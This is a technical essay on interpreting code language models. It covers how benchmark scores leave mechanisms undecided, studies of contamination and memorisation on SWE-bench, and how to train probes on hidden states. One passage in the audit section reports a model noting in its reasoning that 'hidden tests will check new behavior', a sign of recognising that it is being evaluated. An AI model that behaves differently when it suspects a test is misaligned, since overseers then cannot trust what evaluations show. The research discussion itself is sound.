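# Interpreting code language models: what benchmark scores cannot show, and what probing, neuron attribution and layer ablation add

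## Code language models, their internal parts and their benchmarks

A code language model is a neural network that continues source code. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, given the text so far. Ordinary software then picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The training data is mostly public code. OpenAI trained Codex, an early model, on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Programmers now use such models to complete lines, write functions and, when the model is connected to tools for editing files and running commands, repair whole projects.

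Black-box evaluation judges a code model only by its inputs and outputs, usually by running the code it writes. Internal analysis measures or changes the numbers inside the network to learn how it produces that code. Most research takes the black-box approach. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) cites a count in which about 96% of studies put performance first.

### From source text to next-token scores

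Here is a Python function that adds up a list:

```
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

Suppose the model has received everything up to and including the word `return`. The correct continuation is `s`, but grammar alone doesn't determine this, because `x` and `xs` are also defined at this point. For example, `return x` is valid Python, but it returns the last element of the list instead of the sum.

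The network receives text as tokens rather than characters. A tokenizer, a procedure fixed in advance, cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or runs of spaces. Code has a lot of indentation, and when Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces, they needed about 30% fewer tokens for the same code. The cuts also depend on context. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) shows that the characters `-.` form one token when they stand alone, but that token does not appear in the tokenized string `a-.-.b`. The model in that study, which Meta trained to predict what a Python program does as it runs, failed to split this string at the separator. It was right every time on five nested operations over numbers, lists and other non-string data, but only 25% of the time on five nested string operations. Rahmani attributes the failures to tokenization.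 That seems plausible to me, but only up to a point, because the experiment varied the type of data and kept the tokenizer the same.

The model looks up each token in a learned table, and the row of numbers it finds is the token's starting vector. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose table has 52,224 rows of 5,120 numbers each. That model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, then passes the result through 39 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

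A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule, here with h for the hidden state of one token and l for the layer:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ₊₁ + fₗ₊₁

The term a comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and f comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

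Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the token `return`, a head computes a query vector q from the hidden state of `return`, and a key vector k from the hidden state of every token up to and including `return`. The weight on token j is

exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of these vectors, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then mixes transformed copies of the hidden states in those proportions. A head with most of its weight on the `s` of the line above would bring information about that variable to the place where the model needs it. Attention only reaches backwards, though. The hidden state of `s` in `s = 0` can hold nothing specific to the loop below it, which matters to anyone deciding which token's hidden state to examine.

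The feed-forward part takes the hidden state after attention has added its share. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a sum over neurons:

f = Σᵤ nᵤvᵤ, with nᵤ = g(h·wᵤ)

Neuron u compares the hidden state with a learned pattern wᵤ and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function g to get its activation, nᵤ. It then adds the learned vector vᵤ, multiplied by nᵤ, to the layer's output. Without g, one could rotate the whole set of activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single activation would have a special status. Because g acts on each value separately, this no longer works, and a single neuron is more likely, though not certain, to mean something by itself. Papers also differ in what they count as a neuron. Yin and colleagues, who switch off units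 in both the attention and feed-forward modules, count about 1.5 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that it gets so much attention because it is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions. For example, anything layer 20 uses from layer 5 has to go through it.

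After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of `return` by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in attention turns the scores into probabilities. Ignoring the rescaling that models apply to vectors along the way, the score for `s` is a sum, with one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward part and one from the starting vector. Some contributions can push towards the wrong token. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of mistakes in balancing parentheses, traces the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. But these contributions include only direct effects. A neuron in an early layer also changes the input of every later layer, so its direct contribution may be a small part of its total effect on the score.

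### What there is to know about a program

A parser turns `total` into a syntax tree of nested constructs defined by the grammar. The function definition is at the top, with the parameter and three statements below it: an assignment, a loop and a return. The loop has its own children, including the assignment `s = s + x`, which divides into a target and an addition. The tree puts that assignment inside the loop and the `return` outside it, a difference that Python marks only with indentation.

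Data flow links the places that set a value to the places that use it. The `s` in `return s` gets its value from `s = 0` if the list is empty, and otherwise from the last run of `s = s + x`. The syntax tree has several leaves named `s` but does not contain this link.

Then there are the values themselves. An execution trace lists what the variables hold as the program runs, here for `total([3, 4])`:

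| Line that runs | x | s |
|---|---|---|
| `s = 0` | – | 0 |
| `for x in xs` | 3 | 0 |
| `s = s + x` | 3 | 3 |
| `for x in xs` | 4 | 3 |
| `s = s + x` | 4 | 7 |
| `return s` | 4 | 7 |

A Python interpreter can supply the values for such a table automatically. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) recorded the local variables from the interpreter for more than 120 million functions. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the one Rahmani tested, to predict these variables line by line.

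Code is good material for internal analysis because tools can label it automatically. A parser gives the nesting depth of every token, an interpreter gives the value of a variable after every step, and a test checks the code's behaviour. Studying whether hidden states encode English grammar, by contrast, requires annotated sentences, and annotators disagree. The tools for code can also be combined, as the CWM team did to produce functions with known bugs. They swapped variables, removed statements or changed operators in working code, used the syntax tree to discard changes that did not apply, and kept a change only if it made the function's tests fail.

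The labels have limits. A trace holds for one input, and a test covers only the cases it runs. Static analysis of data flow often has to list every assignment that might supply a value, because the actual one depends on the input. All of these labels also describe the program rather than the model, so a researcher can know exactly what `s` holds and still have no independent record of how the network chose the token. Yin and colleagues point out that no established "ground truth" exists for checking explanations of a code model.

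### Scoring the code a model writes

Older evaluations compared the text of generated code with a reference solution, which penalised correct programs that were written differently. Chen and colleagues found that the text-similarity scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily, and argued for running the code instead. Similarity measures are still used for secondary purposes. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax trees and data flow, to monitor the stability of training, but never to choose between models.

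The benchmark that came with Codex, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems. The model gets a function's name, its parameters and a description, and must write the body; on average 7.7 unit tests per problem decide whether the body is right. Since models generate text with some randomness, one attempt says little about a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, one generates n programs for a problem, with n at least k, counts the c that pass, and computes

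pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Suppose a model writes five versions of `total` and two of them pass. For pass@2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A simpler formula uses the pass rate of 0.4 to get 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It allows the same failing program to appear twice in a pair, and it underestimates pass@k on average when k is above 1. At k = 1, both formulas give the pass rate c/n.

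Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). Scores with many samples therefore overstate how useful a model is to a user who wants one answer and has no tests to pick it with. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

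HumanEval-X contains the same 164 problems in five languages. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts, solutions and tests by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, which with Python makes 820 problem–solution pairs. Researchers can therefore damage part of a model and check whether its Python score falls more than its Java score on matching problems. Yin and colleagues do this with three samples per problem, scored by pass@3. With only three samples, pass@3 just records whether any of them passed, and each problem accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of a language's score, so small differences are weak evidence.

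Repository tasks are closer to a programmer's job. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the test files and turned at least one failing test into a passing one. The model gets the issue text and the whole codebase, but not the tests. On average, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the human fix edits about 33. The model's patch must pass the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, plus a median of 51 others that check that existing functions still work.

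In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of these issues. By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In that article OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination (the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data). It suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Harder benchmarks keep appearing, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for issues with images and for longer tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches for correctness and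 against a detailed rubric. Its top score in October 2026 was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

A score on such tasks depends on more than the network. The model usually works as an agent, with software that runs its commands and returns the results. CWM's 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified depended on generating several candidate patches and ranking them before submitting one. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing setup alone could change scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

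### Whether a model succeeds, and how

All of these benchmarks measure whether the model succeeds. If it writes `return s`, the test passes, whether the model followed the data flow from the loop to the last line or reproduced a very common pattern in which a function that starts with `s = 0` ends with `return s`.

How fully a researcher can answer the second question depends on their access to the model. With outputs only, they can still change the input and observe the effect, for example by renaming `s` or by adding a second accumulator and returning that one. Careful experiments of this kind can show how a model fails. Rahmani had the CWM model track variables through long series of swaps, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct next command at every step and left only the resulting values to the model, accuracy reached 90% at 128 steps. The model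 had failed mostly because it wrote down the wrong command, not because it updated the values incorrectly. The experiment did not examine activations, so it does not show which layers or neurons do the updating.

Token probabilities give a finer measure than pass or fail. Comparing the probabilities of `s` and `x` after `return` can show the gap between them narrowing before the output changes. Probabilities can also help choose among samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 44.5% when Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

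Outsiders can examine a model's internal parts only if its weights are open, meaning that they can download the network's parameters. They can then record hidden states and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the code from those states. They can compute how sensitive the output is to each neuron, set neurons to zero, or remove a layer. The CWM team also released checkpoints from several stages of training, so that others can compare the network before and after a stage. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run these analyses on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two highest scorers on FrontierCode 2.0. Independent work on neurons and layers uses models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and someone with access to a much stronger model would have to test whether the results hold there.

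## What a benchmark score leaves undecided

A benchmark might test a model on what the function `total` returns for three lists, `[]`, `[5]` and `[3, 4]`. The model could get all three right by running the loop one step at a time. It could also use a lookup table that holds those three answers and returns 0 for any other list. Or it could add the first and last elements, returning the only element if there is just one and 0 if there are none.

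| List | Loop | Lookup table | First plus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[5]` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `[3, 4]` | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `[4, 3]` | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| `[3, 4, 1]` | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The benchmark covers only the top three rows, so all three procedures score 100%. The lookup table fails on `[4, 3]`. The first-plus-last rule gets that item right but fails on `[3, 4, 1]`.

A code model that scores well may be simulating the program, recalling an answer from its training data, or relying on a surface cue that usually goes with the right answer. Simulation is a realistic explanation because models can be trained to do it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training models on written explanations of real program runs and then rewarding them for predicting outputs. The models learned to simulate execution step by step, even for code they had written themselves.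 The experiments below provide good evidence for recall and surface cues too. A model can also recall the answer to one problem and work out the next, and an average score doesn't show how often it does each.

Adding test items makes a lookup table a less plausible explanation of the score, because the table has to grow with the test while the loop stays the same size. But infinitely many rules give the same answers on any finite set of items and different answers elsewhere. A network trained on much of the world's public code could also conceivably store even a very large table.

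Even a test on every possible list would not show which algorithm a system uses to sum the numbers. One procedure could add them from left to right, while another splits the list in half, sums each half and adds the results, and both would give the same output for every input. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes this difference using terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do it with the same algorithm and functional architecture. A benchmark score is at best evidence of weak equivalence, and only on inputs like those in the test.

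Test items do not determine which function a model computes, and even knowing the function would not tell us what procedure the model uses to compute it. Better tests can greatly narrow the range of possible functions.

The second gap also occurs in real networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks that learned to add numbers on a dial, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a dial of 12. Earlier work had found that such networks treat each number as an angle and add the angles, a method called the "Clock" algorithm. Networks with a similar structure tended to use a different algorithm, "Pizza", which works from the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues in response that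 both are versions of one more abstract algorithm that differ in low-level details. Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on how finely one describes what they do, and both papers had to examine neurons to support their descriptions.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review that compares specialised models with large general ones, also argues that a benchmark score records behaviour but does not measure the mechanism behind it. In the literature it covers, researchers often measured accuracy but rarely looked for the computation that could explain it.

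### Rewriting a repository without changing what it does

One way to test whether a model relies on recall or surface cues is to change how a program looks while keeping its behaviour. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to SWE-bench Verified. Its tool, SchrodingerRepo, gives the agent a rewritten repository with the same bug. The tool paraphrases the issue, shuffles the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code around the bug in another form. It also renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, but it keeps Python's built-in names and those from outside libraries.

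Such a rewrite is useful only if it preserves behaviour. After reordering or rewriting code, the team ran the project's tests and kept a version only if every test that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. For renaming, a translator between the agent and the original repository converts names in both directions. Human reviewers also checked 100 random samples of each kind of change.

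| Model | Original pass@1 | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

The scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall was Gemini's, which the team tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. On the full benchmark, scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most. Paraphrasing the issue left two models' scores unchanged and lowered the third's by 2 points.

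The agents also took more steps. GPT-5.1 went from about 20 actions per task to 33. For the two models whose actions the team classified, more than 80% of the extra actions were searching, reading and trying things out, with little extra editing or testing. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

The most important part of the study is a small control experiment that tests whether the changes simply make the repositories harder to work with. They might, since `LedgerSuite` is a bad name for a set of database queries and would slow down a human programmer too. The team applied all four changes to 110 issues that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could hardly have trained on them. The model solved 17.27% of these issues both before and after the changes. If the changes made any task harder to solve, this score should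 have fallen as well. The number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. These results suggest that the model lost an advantage it had only on familiar code.

The control is weak on its own. It covers one model, whose 17.27% success rate amounts to 19 of 110 issues. A fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved issues, a difference that chance could easily hide. At such a low success rate, the solved issues are also likely to be the easy ones, where names may matter less. A stronger control would test several models on a few hundred new issues.

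Even if the result holds up, it does not show that the models memorised solutions. Django is one of the best-known Python projects, and a developer who has worked on it for years also knows which file to open. That knowledge is useful, but it would also stop helping if someone renamed everything, so the drop in score does not distinguish it from memory of the benchmark.

The same team tested more directly whether the models had memorized specific tasks. They gave each model the task's identifier and revealed the issue description a piece at a time, without access to the repository, while experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. Their standard counted naming an affected file, which a model might do from general knowledge of Django. For more than 18% of tasks, the model produced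 parts of the actual patch or tests, which is much harder to explain without prior exposure.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of an audit of the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82 of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark.

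Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow. For one issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not ask for. Failure on either kind of problem is weak evidence about what the model can do.

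A pass can be suspicious for the same reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It also wrote that "hidden tests will check new behavior", which is one of the signs that some models recognise when they are being evaluated.

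OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and let it question the model under test for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information the tested model revealed. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or verbatim details of the problem. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini gave the corrected pattern for validating usernames when the prompt's only information about the task was its identifier.

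These examples prove that the models saw some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish a rate, so the examples do not show how much of any model's score comes from recall. A model that has memorized a fix may still work out its answer from the code when acting as an agent. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had information that the problem descriptions left out.

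OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. A pipeline of AI agents and researchers flagged 200 tasks as broken, and a group of human engineers flagged 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers flagged this second problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the pipeline flagged it in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

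### Right outputs and wrong intermediate values

A model that predicts a program's output by simulating the program should also know the variables' intermediate values. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 Python problems. Eight models were asked to predict the outputs of 255 correct implementations, written by different language models, and to answer 243 questions about intermediate values, such as what a loop assigns to `arr[1]` in its second iteration. A Python interpreter supplied the values used to determine the correct answers. The paper calls these questions "probes", but they are ordinary text questions, not classifiers on hidden states.

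The table gives two scores for each model. "Outputs" is the share of problems on which the model predicted every output of every implementation correctly. "Intermediate" is the average share of questions about intermediate values the model answered correctly. The prompts asked either for an answer alone or for written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Outputs, answer alone | Intermediate, answer alone | Outputs, with reasoning | Intermediate, with reasoning |
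|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

Gao and colleagues focus on GPT-5, which scores 84.6 on predicting a program's output but 19.0 on intermediate values. They call this "superficial execution", and one possible reading is that the model gets the output right without following the program. However, the model answered the two kinds of question separately, so a wrong answer about `arr[1]` does not show that the value was missing when the model predicted the output. GPT-5's score on intermediate values also more than tripled when the prompt asked for reasoning. And if the scores measured how faithfully a model follows execution, Claude 3.7 would be three times as faithful as GPT-5 despite being far worse at predicting the result. Differences in how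 the models respond when asked for only the answer seem at least as likely an explanation.

GPT-5 got about 95% of equivalent implementations right on average, and got every implementation right on 84.6% of problems. Random slips could explain the difference between these figures, because a model that made independent errors at the same rate would get four implementations in a row right about 83% of the time. The breakdown by author is better evidence that style affects accuracy, since models generally did best on code from their own family. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.2 on implementations that OpenAI's models had written.

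All the strict output scores are multiples of 1/91, which is hard to reconcile with 60 problems, so I would not rely on small differences between them.

### Evidence that models do more than recall

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) used a test that can reveal why a model answered wrongly. They made one small change to a program, such as turning `+` into `-` or `<` into `<=`, and kept the changed program only if it ran without error and gave a different output for the same input. Then they asked models to predict the changed program's output. A model that recognises the original program and ignores the change will give the old output, an error they call reversion.

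On common list functions such as sorting and searching, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, released in late 2023, was right on 91.7% of the originals and 37.3% of the changed versions. In 54.0% of cases it gave the original program's output instead. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.1%, and it gave the original program's output in 16.0% of cases. The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, did far better. o3-mini scored 100% on the originals and 99.9% on the changed versions, and it never gave the original program's output for a changed version.

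The study also tested models on random list-processing programs generated from a small artificial language. These programs are very unlikely to appear in any training data. DeepSeek-Coder-33B got 45.8% of them right and o3-mini got 98.7%. Neither a lookup table nor any simple cue tied to well-known functions can explain o3-mini's result. The programs were short, but the result is still strong evidence that such models can work out what unfamiliar code does.

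In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues showed each model the original and modified versions of each program, without mentioning that one was modified, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about. For common list functions, o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time. For the random programs, it chose the original about half the time. So the model treated the familiar versions differently, even though its accuracy did not depend on which version it saw.

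*SWE Atlas*, a benchmark by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour, and 90 tasks in which it writes tests. The reference solutions are public, so a model might have memorised them. To check for copying, the team compared the lines that successful patches added with those in the reference, dividing the number of lines in common by the number of distinct lines in the two combined. A verbatim copy scores 1. For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues saw no sign of verbatim recall, but they say this does not rule out contamination. A model could remember the plan of a solution and write it in different words.

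Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) found something different in *E2E-SWE*, where each of 186 tasks asks an agent to build a whole software project from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. They measured what share of the 12-token sequences in the agent's output also appeared in the public project behind the task. For eight of the 13 models, this share never exceeded 50%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, with a maximum above 97%. An overlap that high is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these models evidently reproduced large parts of some projects from memory.

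It is less clear whether this helped them. On the tasks with more than 50% overlap, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower than on the other tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With about 25 to 30 tasks in each group, differences of this size could be noise, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

Two models on the leaderboard have similar scores with different origins, which can't be seen from the scores alone. Fable 5 solved 65.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2%. Fable 5 had more than 50% overlap on 30 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not exceed 14.35% on any task.

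### How far better black-box tests go

None of these findings required access to a model's weights, so one could reasonably argue that the problem is bad benchmarks and that better ones would make internal analysis unnecessary.

Better tests rule out many explanations for a correct answer. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that a function returns the list `[395, 666, 7, 4]`. When they renamed the variable `lists` to `var1`, the model answered `395`, which isn't a list. DeepSeek V3 got both versions right. The original item could not distinguish the two models, and the renamed one shows that GPT-4o mini's answer depended on the variable's name. Across ten models, this and similar rewrites lowered most scores and changed some rankings.

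Counterfactual tests change the rules of the programming language instead of the program. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's formal rules. The model had to decide whether the program would run without an error such as a division by zero, and if not, which rule it broke. One condition swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction, and another replaced the symbols with new ones. Open-source coding models did especially poorly in both, and the researchers conclude that these models rely more on their training than on the rules they are given.

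Each of these tests needs interpretation. Guan and colleagues also replaced constants with small calculations, so that `5` became `7 - 2`, and many models lost more than 10% of their accuracy. But a model that simulates the program then has an extra step to get wrong. A model that fails when `+` means subtraction may understand ordinary addition very well but be unable to suppress that knowledge. Rewriting also does not fully remove contamination. When Guan and colleagues trained a model on the original benchmark, its scores on the rewritten versions also changed, though only moderately.

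Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same problem in five separate sessions. On two Django problems the five patches were identical, which Song takes as a sign of memory. The study covers only nine problems and one model, so its evidence is limited. The two fixes are also tiny. One replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two places, which can be written in few other ways, so a competent programmer might also produce the same patch five times.

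Suppose a model's score does not change after renaming, and the model handles mutated programs without reverting to the original outputs and follows swapped rules. Dependence on names and plain recall of old outputs are then poor explanations of its success on these items, but several questions remain open.

Different procedures can pass all of those tests. A model might ignore names, recognise the structure of a familiar program and recall its result, which would pass the renaming test but fail the mutation test. A model could pass both by simulating the program from the start, or by recalling the familiar version's result and correcting it for the change. Researchers can design a further test to distinguish these two procedures, but only after thinking of both.

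As with Rahmani's experiment on swaps, the results also do not show where in the network the computation happens, or whether the model holds the value of `s` before writing it. This matters particularly for reasoning models. When o3-mini works through a program in text, much of the tracking of variables may happen in that text, so its near-perfect score reveals little about what the network computes for a single token. Failures are just as ambiguous. *From Brewing to Resolution*, which a later section describes, compares loops with matching unrolled programs and finds that errors on the two arise at different stages inside the model.

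Finally, a test cannot show for certain how a program handles inputs that the test leaves out. A version of `total` that returns 0 whenever the list contains 7193 would pass almost any set of random tests. Rewriting the test items would reveal the error only if someone happened to include that number.

### Decisions for which a score is enough

Many decisions don't depend on how a model reaches its answers. A company that wants to know which of two models fixes more of its bugs can run both with the same tools on recent bugs from its own code and count the working fixes. If the tests are sound and next month's bugs resemble last month's, the model with the better score is the better choice. Even if a model scores well because it is familiar with Django, that familiarity is an advantage to a team that works on Django. A developer deciding whether to accept a patch should test and read it,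 and doesn't need to know how the model produced it.

Public scores often fail these conditions because the items are old, the tests are faulty or the repositories are much better known than the buyer's own. A company with unusual internal names and little public code should expect a lower success rate than the one reported on SWE-bench Verified, and SchrodingerRepo gives a rough idea of how much lower. The score also doesn't reflect properties of the code that the tests do not check. If a project must avoid copying licensed code, the overlap figures in E2E-SWE matter more than the four-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

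A benchmark score is not enough when a decision depends on cases unlike those in the test, or when someone needs to find the cause of a failure to repair it. It also cannot establish that a model "understands data flow", although people often claim this on the basis of a good result. The claim that a model represents the link between `return s` and the assignments above it is about the model's hidden states, and the usual first step in checking it is to train a probe on them.

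## Training a probe on a code model's hidden states

The name `s` occurs four times in `total`, twice inside the loop and twice outside it, and its spelling doesn't show which occurrences are which. To test whether the hidden states do, a researcher collects the hidden state of each variable occurrence in thousands of programs, labels it "in a loop" or "not in a loop", and trains a probe to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the hidden states carry information about loops.

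### From a property to a test score

The probed property must be one that a tool can label and that cannot be inferred from a token's spelling. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports probes that distinguished 24 syntactic constructs with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at each of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. But all of these constructs have keywords, so a probe could succeed by recognising words such as `for`. The near-perfect scores in the earliest layers, where the hidden states contain little context, are consistent with this explanation.

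A parser or an interpreter supplies the probe's training labels. Yin and colleagues parse the HumanEval-X programs and label every token with its type of syntax-tree node, such as a loop or an addition. Labels for runtime values come from running the program. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on programs for a simple grid world. Linear probes on the transformer's hidden states recovered the program's current and future states.

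Researchers can also generate programs that rule out shortcuts. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) uses 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program has a gap where the model must choose between two functions, such as one that adds 1 to a number and one that returns the length of a list. The argument's type alone determines which function fits. Names and constants are random and differ between the versions, so a probe cannot learn that a variable called `n` is usually an integer.

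Next, the researcher has to match the parser's tokens to the model's. A parser treats `from_image` as one name, while a tokenizer may split it into several pieces, each with its own hidden state. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, average the pieces' hidden states, which is standard practice and adds no parameters to the probe. But if the model can't attend to later tokens, the first piece's state is computed without the rest of the name, so using only the last piece's state may work better. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, train a small attention layer to weight the pieces. This works for code of any length, but it gives the probe more parameters.

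Mistakes at this step are easy to miss. Gorgone and Carcassi's first results for CodeLlama-7B were too low because their software had split the special marker for the gap into four ordinary tokens. They found the error only after reviewers asked about tokenization.

Which position to probe depends on where the model could have the information. Gorgone and Carcassi probe the position at which the model must name the function, because by then it has received the argument and both definitions. For a property of a whole program, one can average the hidden states of all tokens, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does, but this blurs information that only a few tokens carry. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which predicts whether generated code is correct, also tries joining the states of several fixed positions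 and feeding the whole sequence to a larger probe.

Few researchers know in advance which layer to probe, so most train a separate probe for each. They should pick the best layer on validation data rather than on the test set, because with 32 layers to choose from, the highest test score will be partly luck.

Training then fits the formula

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W has one row of weights per label, and b has one number per label. Each row of W gives its label a score, and softmax, the exponentiate-and-divide step from attention, turns the scores into probabilities. CodeLlama-7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for the eight types in Gorgone and Carcassi's study has 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 32,776 parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce −log p for the correct label, averaged over the examples. The code model's own weights stay frozen, because otherwise the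 model could learn the property during the experiment.

The test set must consist of whole programs that the probe has not seen. If tokens from one program appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score higher by memorizing the names in that program. The score also needs a baseline, which can be the share of the most common label, the result on an untrained network, or the result on a control task, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own learning.

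### Linear or nonlinear, one token or two

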